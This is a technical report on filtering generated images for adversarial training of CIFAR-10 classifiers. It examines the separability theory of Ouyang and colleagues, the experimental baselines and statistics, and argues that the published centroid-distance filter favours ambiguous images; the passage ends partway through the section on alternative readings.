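# Filtering generated images for adversarial training: separability, gradient norm and entropy

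## Adversarial training on generated images

Neural networks that classify ordinary photographs well usually fail on images that an attacker has changed imperceptibly. Adversarial training, the most widely used remedy, trains a classifier on such altered images so that small malicious changes do not alter its output. It needs many more images than ordinary training does. Since 2021 researchers have supplied the extra images with generative models, which learn from a set of real images to produce new ones of the same kind. A generator can produce millions of images, but their quality is uneven and some have the wrong class label. A filter is meant to address this by scoring every generated image so that training uses only the best-scoring ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works better than training on an unselected batch of the same size, and the differences are often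 small.

### The objective and the limit on the attacker

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for a classifier with weights $\theta$, $y$ for the correct label of image $x$, $\ell$ for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels. Training then looks for the weights that solve

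$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad S=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}.$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum represents training, which fits the weights to those worst cases. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image, so all the values may change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$.

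Most work on generated data uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual limit on the attacker's changes is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate it. PGD starts from a random $\delta$ inside the limit, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back whatever exceeds the limit, and repeats, typically for ten steps per image. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and for this reason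 gives no confidence intervals for most of its results.

The main experiment on filters comes from Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process*, and it trains with a variant of this loss named TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES splits the loss on each image into two terms:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x;\theta)\,\big\|\,f(x+\delta;\theta)\big).$$

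The cross-entropy $\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, so the second term penalises any change the attacker can cause in the prediction. The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and resistance to attack. The label $y$ appears only in the cross-entropy, so a generated image with a wrong label does some damage under TRADES, but the KL term remains usable. In the plain min-max loss, by contrast, the whole term depends on the label.

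### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when a stated attack may change each image within a stated limit. Generated images can affect the two differently. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added images from different generators to CIFAR-10. Images from StyleGAN2 raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points and robust accuracy by 3.73. Images from a diffusion model raised clean accuracy by less (up to 2.05 points) but robust accuracy by more (6.29). Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which generated images make a classifier robust.

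A weak attack overstates robust accuracy because it misses some vulnerable images. The common standard is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one works without access to the network's gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The Gowal and Rebuffi papers mostly report results on a different mixture, AA+MT, which runs two of the self-adjusting PGD attacks and then a multi-targeted attack, with ten restarts of 200 steps, that targets each wrong class in turn.

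AA+MT has a reputation as the harder test, and on CIFAR-10 it is slightly harder. For five classifiers that Gowal and colleagues scored both ways, the AA+MT scores were equal to the AutoAttack scores or at most 0.13 points lower. The order reverses on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, where Rebuffi and colleagues found AutoAttack scores between 0.4 and 0.8 points below the AA+MT scores of the same classifiers. So there is no fixed correction for converting between the two scores. Comparing a classifier trained on filtered images and scored with AutoAttack to one trained on unfiltered images and scored with AA+MT can create or hide a difference as large as the effect of the filter.

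### Why robustness takes more data

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust classification can need substantially more examples than ordinary classification, even in a very simple statistical model. The model has two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and examples $x$ drawn from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension. A linear classifier outputs the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Ouyang and colleagues give its two error rates in closed form, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$:

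$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{clean}}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),\qquad \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{robust}}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

The strongest attack shifts each coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

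If $\theta$ is the average of $yx$ over $n$ training examples, sampling noise leaves a small spurious weight on every coordinate. The effects of these weights largely cancel on unaltered examples, but an attacker can exploit all of them together, and gains more from doing so as the number of dimensions grows. In the regime that Ouyang and colleagues analyse ($\sigma=(nd)^{1/4}$, $\|\mu\|^2=d$, $\epsilon<1/2$, and $d$ much larger than $n$), the formulas give a clean error of roughly one in six, while the attacker's deduction grows in proportion to $\epsilon(d/n)^{1/4}$ and eventually far exceeds the margin. A classifier that used the true direction $\mu$ would do well on both unaltered and attacked examples, but there are too few training examples to estimate $\mu$ accurately.

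Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that the additional examples need no human labels. A first classifier, trained on the $n$ labelled examples, labels a larger unlabelled set, and the final classifier learns from that newly labelled set. Ouyang and colleagues adapt the proof to a final classifier that learns from both sets. If the extra examples follow the true distribution and $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n}$ is not too small, their bound implies that the expected robust error is at most 0.001 once the number of extra examples reaches $288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n}$ times $n$. The constant 288 is an artefact of the proof and doesn't indicate how many examples are needed in practice, but the growth with $d/n$ is informative.

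Experiments on photographs agree with the theory. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, a convolutional network with 36 million weights that is usually used in these experiments, on CIFAR-10 alone and reached 54.44% robust accuracy under AA+MT. Adding 500,000 real images from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by a classifier, raised this to 63.05%. The collection's maintainers have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, which is another reason to want a substitute.

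### Generate, label, mix

The method of Gowal and colleagues uses no data beyond the original training set. They first train two networks on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images: a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier that labels the generated images. Of the four deep generative models they tried, the most useful was a denoising diffusion model (DDPM), which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. The labeller doesn't need to be robust because it handles only unaltered images, and ordinary classifiers are more accurate on those. Theirs scored 95.68% on the test set, while their adversarially trained networks stayed below 89%.

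Next they drew images from the generator and let the labeller assign each one a class, its pseudo-label, until they had 100,000 images in every class, a million in all. The robust classifier then trained on real and generated images together. With $g$ for the labeller, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}$ for the real training set and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the generated images, the mixed loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(f(\tilde x+\delta;\theta),g(\tilde x)\big)\Big].$$

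In practice $\alpha$ is the share of real images in each training batch. At $\alpha=1$ the formula reduces to adversarial training on real images, and at $\alpha=0$ the classifier learns from generated images only. (The formula shows the plain min-max loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiments Gowal and colleagues put TRADES in its place.)

With a million DDPM images and a well-chosen $\alpha$, the WRN-28-10's accuracy under AA+MT rose from 54.44% to 60.73%, and larger generated sets raised it further. Robust training on DDPM images alone gave 58.43%, which is better than real images alone. Images from BigGAN, an older kind of generator, gave only 43.34% alone, but they helped a little in a suitable mixture. The best value of $\alpha$ differed between generators. A filter also changes the generated data, so it may shift the best mixture too.

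### When generated images can help

To explain why images from an imperfect generator, labelled by an imperfect classifier, can help, Rebuffi and colleagues state three conditions in an appendix. Together, these conditions are sufficient for training on generated images to match training on the true distribution, in the limit of unlimited network capacity and computing power. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all real images and $S(x)$ the set of images within the attacker's limit of $x$.

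- The labeller is accurate: ideally, $g(x)$ equals the true label for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$.
- Accidental attacks are unlikely. The generator seldom produces an image $\tilde x$ outside $\mathcal{X}$ that lies in $S(x')$ for some real image $x'$ and yet receives a different label, $g(\tilde x)\neq g(x')$.
- Coverage is sufficient, meaning that every real image has a non-zero probability of coming out of the generator.

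The middle condition concerns only generated images close to a real one. A network of unlimited capacity can fit a strange image far from all real ones without changing its behaviour on the real ones. But if a generated image lies within the perturbation limit of a real image and has a different label, the network cannot be robust at that point. Rebuffi and colleagues consider such conflicts rare, because random sampling almost never produces an adversarial image.

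Even very poor images can meet these conditions. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of each class and sampled from it, which produced coloured blurs. Robust accuracy still rose by 0.93 points when these blurs made up 20% of each batch.

Actual networks have limited capacity, though, and for them the revised theory of Gowal and colleagues requires both an accurate labeller and a generator whose distribution equals the true one. To test how far capacity makes up for a bad generator, they treated BigGAN's output as the "real" data and trained on 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images. Coverage alone helped a large network much more than a small one. When the 1% covered all ten classes, their largest network outscored their smallest by 17.37 points.

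They also varied the labeller. The WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy with the labeller that was right on 95.68% of test images, and 58.15% with one that was right on only 74.47%. Raising labeller accuracy by 21 points raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points. A filter that only removes wrong labels would probably help little once the labeller is as accurate as theirs.

Filtering can help meet some of these conditions but break others. It can remove mislabelled images, and so some of the conflicts near real images. But it also narrows the distribution, and a rule that systematically rejects one kind of picture can leave gaps in coverage or pull the training data away from the true distribution. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so breaking one does not prove that a filter does harm, and experiments are needed to determine its effect.

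### Where a filter enters, and what it has to beat

Filtering takes place between labelling and training. The filter scores each image in the pool of pseudo-labelled generated images and keeps the $K$ best in every class, which replace $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ in the mixed loss. The rest of the recipe can stay the same. Gowal and colleagues already did something similar for two of their generators, keeping the images that their labeller scored highest.

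Showing that a filter helps requires a baseline without it, and three such baselines are reasonable. A filter might, for example, keep one million images from a pool of five million.

The equal-size comparison is between the filtered million images and the unfiltered baseline, a million images taken from the same generator without selection. Because the two sets are the same size, any reliable difference comes from the choice of images. This is the right test of whether a scoring rule picks images that are more useful than average. It is also lenient, because it ignores the four million images that the filter discarded.

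The whole-pool comparison puts those images back and trains on all five million. A filter that helps at equal size can still do worse than the whole pool if the rejected images were less useful but not harmful. Discarding them may not shorten training either. Rebuffi and colleagues fix the length of training at the equivalent of 800 passes over CIFAR-10, or 40 million image draws, of which 70% (28 million) are generated images. With the same amount of training, each image in a selected million would be drawn about 28 times, and each image in the full five million between five and six times. Filtering therefore helps only if many repetitions of good images train a better classifier than a few repetitions of a more varied set.

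The equal-compute comparison gives both sides the same total compute budget, including what it takes to generate and score the pool. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that generating 100 million DDPM images takes more than 99 GPU-days, or about one GPU-day per million. The filter in the example therefore uses about four GPU-days more than the unfiltered baseline before training starts. Scoring adds an amount that depends on the rule. The labeller's confidence is computed along with the pseudo-label, a gradient-based score needs an extra backward pass through a network for every image in the pool, and a score based on the adversarial loss needs an attack on every image first. The unfiltered baseline could use the same compute for more images, a larger classifier or longer training. This is the comparison that matters when deciding how to use a fixed budget. If the pool already exists, as with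 the sets that Gowal and colleagues published, only scoring and training count.

Each of the three comparisons needs the same generator, labeller, network and attack on both sides, and the same effort spent tuning $\alpha$. If an experimenter tunes $\alpha$ for the filtered set but reuses an old value for the baseline, the comparison measures the effect of the tuning as well as the filter.

Even then, a difference can be due to chance, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random, so two training runs with identical settings end with different weights. Ten WRN-28-10 networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images scored 54.44% with a spread of ±0.39 points. In the main CIFAR-10 results of Ouyang and colleagues, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over three runs was between 0.06 and 0.28 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, a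 gain of 0.3 points means 30 more images classified correctly.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 points and each side has three runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and an ordinary t-test at the 5% level needs a gap of nearly 0.6 points. Establishing a gain of 0.3 points would take about seven runs a side. The usual protocol of Gowal and Rebuffi, which trains two networks and reports the one that does better on a small validation set, is adequate for a gain of six points but provides almost no evidence about a gain of 0.3. Each repetition should also draw a fresh pool and a fresh unselected sample, since otherwise a lucky or unlucky baseline sample affects every run in the same way.

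## Selecting by class separability

One way to filter generated images is to keep those that lie well inside their own class and drop those that could pass for another. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng make the theoretical case for this rule in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (2023), the conference version of their 2022 paper. Using a simple statistical model, they argue that synthetic data whose classes are further apart than the real ones trains a more robust classifier than the same number of samples at the real spacing. This result motivates their sampler, Contrastive-DP, which pushes images apart as it generates them. They also test a filter meant to pick the most distinguishable images from a finished pool.

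The theory supports the filter less than it appears to, because it describes moving whole classes, whereas a filter can only discard samples. In the same kind of model, discarding samples can do harm in cases where moving classes helps. A separate problem is that the filter's published definition, taken literally, can rank ambiguous images above typical ones.

### Synthetic classes with adjustable spacing

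The theory adds a generator to the earlier two-class normal model, in which the real classes have means $\pm\mu$. The generator need not reproduce the true distribution. Its two classes have means $\pm\tilde\mu$ and the same noise as the real ones. In the most important special case, $\tilde\mu=c\mu$, so $c$ sets the spacing between the classes. At $c=1$ the synthetic data follow the true distribution, and at $c=2$ the class means are twice as far apart as the real ones.

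Training starts with $n$ labelled real examples. Their average, $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{inter}}=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$, serves as the labeller and gives each of $\tilde n$ synthetic samples the pseudo-label $\tilde y_j=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{inter}}^\top\tilde x_j)$. The final weights are the average over both sets:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}}=\frac{1}{n+\tilde n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i+\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_j\tilde x_j\Big)=(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha\gamma\,\tilde\mu+\tilde\delta .$$

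Here $\alpha$ is the synthetic share of the training set (in the earlier mixed loss, it was the real share), $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones, and $\tilde\delta$ is the combined noise. If 84% of the pseudo-labels are correct, $\gamma$ is 0.68. Wrong pseudo-labels shrink the contribution of $\tilde\mu$ without changing its direction.

Proposition 3.2 of the paper describes which synthetic means give a low clean error when $\tilde n$ is large. The clean error depends only on the angle between the final weights and $\mu$. Separating the synthetic classes at right angles to $\mu$ therefore doesn't help clean classification. The best choice is $\tilde\mu=c\mu$, and the error falls as $c$ grows.

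The target direction is different for the robust error. If all weights are positive, the attacker's deduction $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$ has the same effect as replacing the class mean $\mu$ by $\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. If every coordinate of $\mu$ also exceeds $\epsilon$, the most robust weights are proportional to $\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1$, and the best synthetic mean is $c(\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1)$, where a larger $c$ again gives a lower error. The subtraction matters most for weakly informative coordinates. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a coordinate whose mean is 2 keeps 1.5, while one whose mean is 0.6 keeps only 0.1, so a robust classifier should give it almost no weight. When all coordinates of $\mu$ are equal, the clean and robust directions are the same.

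The reason that spacing helps is visible in an identity from the proof. For $\tilde\mu=c\mu$,

$$\frac{\|\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}}\|^2}{(\mu^\top\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}})^2}=\frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2}+\frac{\|\tilde\delta_\perp\|^2}{\big((1-\alpha+c\gamma\alpha)\|\mu\|^2+\mu^\top\tilde\delta\big)^2},$$

where $\tilde\delta_\perp$ is the part of the noise at right angles to $\mu$. A smaller left-hand side means a lower clean error. The first term on the right is a floor that no training data can lower, because it belongs to the best linear classifier for the real distribution. The second term is noise relative to signal, and a larger $c$ makes the signal stronger. Greater spacing thus works as a substitute for more samples. It brings the classifier to the floor sooner but cannot take it below.

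The proof of the proposition glosses over one point that turns out to matter for filters. It takes the direction of $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}}$ to approach that of $\tilde\mu$ as $\tilde n$ grows, as if the noise averaged out completely. Most of it does. But the labeller sees each sample with its noise included, so a sample whose noise happens to push it along the labeller's direction tends to get the label that agrees with the push. Along that one direction the noise adds up. If $u$ is the unit vector along the labeller's weights and $\varphi$ the standard normal density, what remains with unlimited synthetic data is $2\sigma\varphi(c\,\mu^\top u/\sigma)\,u$, a constant pull towards the labeller. Since this term shrinks as $c$ grows, the paper's conclusion about the clean error survives, and the benefit of spacing is larger than the proposition implies. (The 2022 version treats $\tilde\delta$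 as ordinary noise with mean zero. The 2023 version acknowledges the dependence when it proves its theorem on sample size, and bounds it there.)

### How many samples the spacing saves

That theorem, numbered 3.4, is the main theoretical addition of the 2023 version. It extends the earlier bound for extra data from the true distribution, under the same assumptions, to synthetic means $\pm c\mu$. The expected robust error is at most 0.001 if

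$$\tilde n\;\ge\;\frac{288\,n}{c}\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

Doubling the spacing halves the number of synthetic samples that suffice. In this regime, the synthetic means are multiples of $\mu$ rather than $\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1$ because the classifier with weights $\mu$ is already almost optimal on both kinds of error.

In the proof, wider spacing strengthens the signal in each sample and makes the labeller more accurate, since synthetic samples further from the boundary are harder to mislabel. The proof probably supports a stronger dependence on $c$ than the one stated. It divides the noise by the square of the signal, which would support replacing $c$ with $c^2$ when $c$ is at least 1. Doubling the spacing would then cut the requirement to a quarter. The formula is less well supported for $c$ below 1, because the step that bounds the labelling errors assumes $c\ge1$.

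The theorem doesn't prove that a classifier trained at $c=1$ needs more samples than one trained at $c=2$. The simulations are better evidence for that.

### The simulations

Ouyang and colleagues trained a labeller on real samples and used it to pseudo-label synthetic samples drawn with means $\pm c\mu$. They then trained the final classifier adversarially on the synthetic samples alone, whereas the theory also includes the real ones. They tested on 10,000 further real samples and repeated the experiment 50 times. In the main simulation, the data have 100 dimensions, all coordinates of $\mu$ are equal, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The average robust accuracies were as follows.

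| Training data | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 68.4% | 75.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Synthetic, $c=0.5$ | 46.1% | 60.5% | 73.3% | 78.5% |
| Synthetic, $c=1$ | 65.6% | 75.6% | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| Synthetic, $c=1.5$ | 76.0% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

With ten samples, the effect is large. Synthetic data at $c=1.5$ gave 76.0% robust accuracy, compared with 65.6% at $c=1$ and 46.1% at $c=0.5$, and beat ten real samples by 7.6 points. Clean accuracy also rose with $c$, from 75.6% at $c=0.5$ to 94.0% at $c=1.5$, compared with 90.2% for real data. The $c=1$ data gave 2.8 points less robust accuracy than real data, presumably because some pseudo-labels were wrong, since the distribution is the same.

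With 100 samples, the advantage of $c=1.5$ over real data shrinks to one point, as the identity above predicts. The reported accuracies fit a mean of squared length 4 and noise of standard deviation 1, and for those values the best possible linear classifier has a robust accuracy of 84.1%, which leaves little room for improvement. In the table, 10 samples at $c=1.5$ did about as well as 20 real ones, 20 did nearly as well as 50, and 50 did slightly better than 100. This suggests that each sample at $c=1.5$ was as useful as a little over two real ones, close to the $1.5^2=2.25$ expected from the squared dependence on $c$.

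In the main table of the 2022 version, Ouyang and colleagues mistakenly repeated the $c=0.5$ results in the row for real data, so real data appears to score 46.1% with ten samples. The appendix of that version has the correct figure, 68.4%.

The pattern does not hold in two dimensions. These simulations set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 and vary the angle between $\mu$ and $\mathbf 1$, which controls how much the clean and robust directions differ. At 0°, real data had the best robust accuracy at every sample size (75.9% with ten samples), and data at $c=1.5$ (75.2%) did worse than data at $c=0.5$ (75.4%). At 30°, greater spacing did give the best results. At 60°, the order changed with the sample size, and real data did best with a hundred samples. At 90°, data at $c=1$ did best at every sample size.

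These exceptions probably don't refute the theory. With only two dimensions, ten samples already fix the direction well, and at 0° the best linear classifier has a robust accuracy of about 76.0%, so every entry is within about a point of that ceiling. Drawing a fresh test set of 10,000 samples would by itself shift a robust accuracy of 76% by about 0.4 points. Several reported standard deviations over 50 repetitions are below 0.1 points, which suggests that the repetitions shared one test set. Some averages also lie slightly above the theoretical ceiling, which only an easier-than-average test set can explain. Differences of half a point between rows therefore mean little if the rows used different test sets. The two-dimensional results do show that spacing brings no visible benefit once samples are plentiful relative to the dimension.

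Another two-dimensional simulation placed the synthetic means along the robust direction, at $\pm c(\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1)$. At 30°, synthetic data with $c=1.5$ gave robust accuracy about one point higher than real data (77.5% against 76.3% with ten samples). At 60°, it made no real difference to robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% with a hundred real samples to 90.8%. The clean and robust directions are far apart at that angle, so data arranged for one are poorly suited to the other.

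### An earlier result on shifted data

The idea that data from the wrong distribution can be as good as data from the right one, or better, is older. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied unlabelled samples from a shifted domain, such as photographs whose lighting and backgrounds differ from those in the training set. Their model is more general than the one above because it passes the two-class normal samples through a nonlinear function, as many deep generators do, and its classifier is linear in a fixed set of features rather than in the raw input. As in the simulations of Ouyang and colleagues, they use the labelled data only to train the labeller, and the final classifier learns from the pseudo-labelled samples alone.

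Their main guarantee concerns how much shift is tolerable. Without extra data, any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ labelled examples to be robust. With shifted data, a fixed number of labelled examples suffices, together with on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$ unlabelled ones, provided that the shift is small in the sense that

$$\max_{k=1,2}\frac{\|\tilde\mu_k-\mu_k\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}<c_0\qquad\text{for some constant } c_0\le\tfrac14 .$$

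The numerator is the distance between a real class mean and its shifted counterpart, and the denominator is the distance between the two shifted classes. For synthetic means $\pm c\mu$ the ratio is $|c-1|/(2c)$, which is below one quarter only when $c$ is between 2/3 and 2. Under this guarantee, a change in spacing is therefore a deviation that the method can tolerate within limits. Ouyang and colleagues treat an increase in spacing as an improvement and set no upper limit. The two results are compatible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

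Another theorem by Deng and colleagues is closer to the later work. It gives a setting in which data with the shifted mean $\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1$ lead to a robust error no higher than that from data of the original domain. In the notation of Ouyang and colleagues, this mean is the robust direction with $c=1$. Their 2023 paper describes it that way, but the 2022 version described it as the limit of very large $c$. Their contribution is to let $c$ vary.

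Deng and colleagues also tested shifted data on photographs. They used a few keywords to collect 500,000 noisy images of the CIFAR-10 categories from Bing within hours, and called the set Cheap-10. Adding these images substantially improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This supports the claim that extra images need not match the original distribution closely. It is not evidence for spacing, because they did not select the images for being easy to tell apart.

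### Filtering is not the same as moving the classes apart

Both theories compare generators. A filter selects from one generator's output, so it can make the classes look further apart only by discarding the samples between them. A small example, original to this report, shows why this isn't equivalent to choosing a generator whose classes are further apart.

Let the labeller's weights point along a unit vector $u$. The true mean $\mu$ has a component of length 1 along $u$ and one of length 0.5 perpendicular to it, so the labeller is 26.6° off the best direction for clean accuracy. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. As in the theory, the final classifier is the average of the pseudo-labelled samples. The number of samples is unlimited, so sampling noise does not affect the result.

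| Training data | Correct labels | Mean along $u$ | Mean across $u$ | Angle from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 84.1% | 1.17 | 0.34 | 10.3° |
| Only samples with $\lvert u^\top x\rvert>2$ | 99.2% | 2.52 | 0.49 | 15.5° |
| All samples, mean doubled ($c=2$) | 97.7% | 2.02 | 0.95 | 1.2° |

Training on all the samples already reduces the error from the labeller's 26.6° to 10.3°. The labeller ignores the direction across $u$, but the samples it marks as positive lie somewhat to the correct side in that direction, and averaging reveals this tendency. The remaining error comes from the pull described earlier, which here adds $2\varphi(1)=0.48$ to the component along $u$.

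The filter keeps samples whose projection on $u$ has an absolute value above 2. About 16% of the samples pass, and nearly all of them have correct labels, but the classifier trained on them is worse. Selection on $u$ gives no information about the noise perpendicular to $u$, so the mean in that direction can rise at most to its true value of 0.5. The mean along $u$ rises from 1.17 to 2.52, far above its true value of 1, because the samples that pass are mostly those whose noise happened to point along $u$. The average therefore turns towards the labeller's direction. A threshold of 1, which keeps about half the samples, gives 12.2°, and the result approaches the labeller's direction as the threshold rises.

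Doubling the mean raises label accuracy almost as much as the filter does, but it scales both components of $\mu$ by the same factor. Their ratio is nearly correct, and the classifier ends up 1.2° from the target.

The differences in accuracy are modest in this example. Clean error is 13.2% for the best linear classifier, 13.6% after training on all samples, 14.1% after training on the filtered samples, and 15.9% for the labeller alone.

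The filter does worst under the assumption of unlimited data. With limited data in many dimensions, the average also contains random noise in every direction unrelated to $\mu$. Filtered samples stand out better against this noise because their signal is stronger. With one kept sample per dimension, a classifier trained on the filtered samples is about 26° from $\mu$, and one trained on the same number of unselected samples is about 41° away. A classifier trained on the whole pool, which is more than six times as large, is only about 21° away. In this model, filtering gives the better classifier at equal sample size as long as it keeps fewer than about twelve samples per dimension. But training on the whole pool is better at every sample size in this example, so the filter's advantage depends on leaving the rejected samples out of the comparison.

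The result also depends on the direction the filter uses to score samples. If the filter scored them by their projection on $\mu$ itself, with the same threshold of 2, the classifier would end up within a hundredth of a degree of the target. Anyone who knew $\mu$ would not need the filter, but the comparison suggests that real filters might work if the scoring network has information that the labeller lacks. A different and better network could correct some of the labeller's errors, which a score computed from the labeller's own output repeats.

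Unlike this model, which averages its training data, an image classifier is fitted to reproduce the labels. Given unlimited data, logistic regression, the simplest linear method of that kind, would return exactly $u$ in all three rows of the table, because the pseudo-labels are by construction the sign of $u^\top x$. Neither filtering nor spacing would make any difference. Deep networks don't fit the labels perfectly and have many more possible directions, and no formula predicts how strongly the labeller's pull affects them. The example also has only two classes, leaves out the attacker and measures the angle from the clean optimum. It can't be used to predict what a filter does on CIFAR-10. It does remove one argument for filtering, because the theorem about $c$ gives no reason to expect selected samples to behave like samples from better-separated classes.

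### The published filter

For photographs, distance between classes has to mean distance between embeddings, since two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Ouyang and colleagues use a trained WRN-28-10 to compute the embedding $h(x)$ of each image. For each class $k$ they compute the centroid $m_k$, the average embedding of the samples in that class. The score of an image is the sum of its ordinary Euclidean (L2) distances to the centroids of all the classes. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10,

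$$s(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\|h(x)-m_k\|_2 ,$$

and within each class the filter keeps the $K$ images with the smallest scores. The stated aim is to select the samples that are "most distinguishable".

The pseudo-labels in these experiments come from LaNet, a classifier separate from the network that computes the embedding. The score may therefore carry information that the labels lack, which is the favourable possibility mentioned above. It is unclear from the description whether the centroids are averages over real images, generated images or both. Centroids of generated images inherit the labeller's mistakes, because the pseudo-labels determine which images enter each average.

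The larger difficulty is that a small sum of distances to all ten centroids means an image is close to all the classes at once, which is nearly the opposite of being distinguishable. A symmetric arrangement makes this easy to check. If the ten centroids are the corners of a regular simplex (the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, in which all corners are equally far apart) and each is at distance 1 from the centre, then any two centroids are $\sqrt{20/9}\approx1.49$ apart.

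An image at its own centroid, the most typical member of its class, is at distance 0 from that centroid and 1.49 from each of the nine others, so its score is $9\times1.49=13.4$. An image at the centre is at distance 1 from all ten centroids, which makes it as ambiguous as possible, and its score is $10\times1=10$. The filter keeps small scores, so the rule as written ranks the ambiguous image first. The table adds two more positions and the scores under a different reading of the rule.

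| Position of the image's embedding | Sum over all ten centroids | Distance to own centroid only |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, equally far from all classes | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| Halfway between own centroid and another | 11.8 | 0.75 |
| At own centroid | 13.4 | 0.00 |
| Twice as far from the centre as own centroid | 22.0 | 1.00 |

The sum rises steadily along every straight line from the centre, and an image twice as far out as its centroid gets the worst score of the four. That image corresponds to $c=2$ in the theory.

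The same problem arises when the class centroids don't form a simplex. The point with the smallest sum of distances to the centroids is their geometric median, which usually lies between the classes when they are spread out in several directions. The rule would favour typical images only in a class whose centroid is near that median. With two classes, every point on the line segment between the centroids has the same total distance to them, so the sum gives no basis for choosing among those points.

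Real embeddings are less regular, and few generated images will lie near the exact centre. But the ranking depends only on the images' relative distance from the centre, so the tendency should persist. In every class, the filter as written would select images that resemble the other classes over images typical of their own. Such images might be useful for robustness, because samples near the boundary help the classifier locate it, but that would be a different rationale from the paper's.

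### Other readings, and whether code settles them

The wording leaves some doubt about what Ouyang and colleagues computed. They refer to "the centroid of all classes" but define it as the mean of all samples "in this class", a single class. They then describe adding the distances together, which makes sense only for several centroids. Finally, they say to select the samples with the smallest distance in each class, which would make sense if the distance ran from an image to the centroid of its own class.

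The filter keeps typical images under this own-centroid reading. In the simplex example, the image at its own centroid ranks first with a score of 0, followed by the image halfway to another class with 0.75. The most ambiguous image, at the centre, and the image twice as far out tie for last with 1. The rule penalises distance from the centroid in any direction, including away from all other classes. It makes each class more compact and leaves the centroids roughly where they were.

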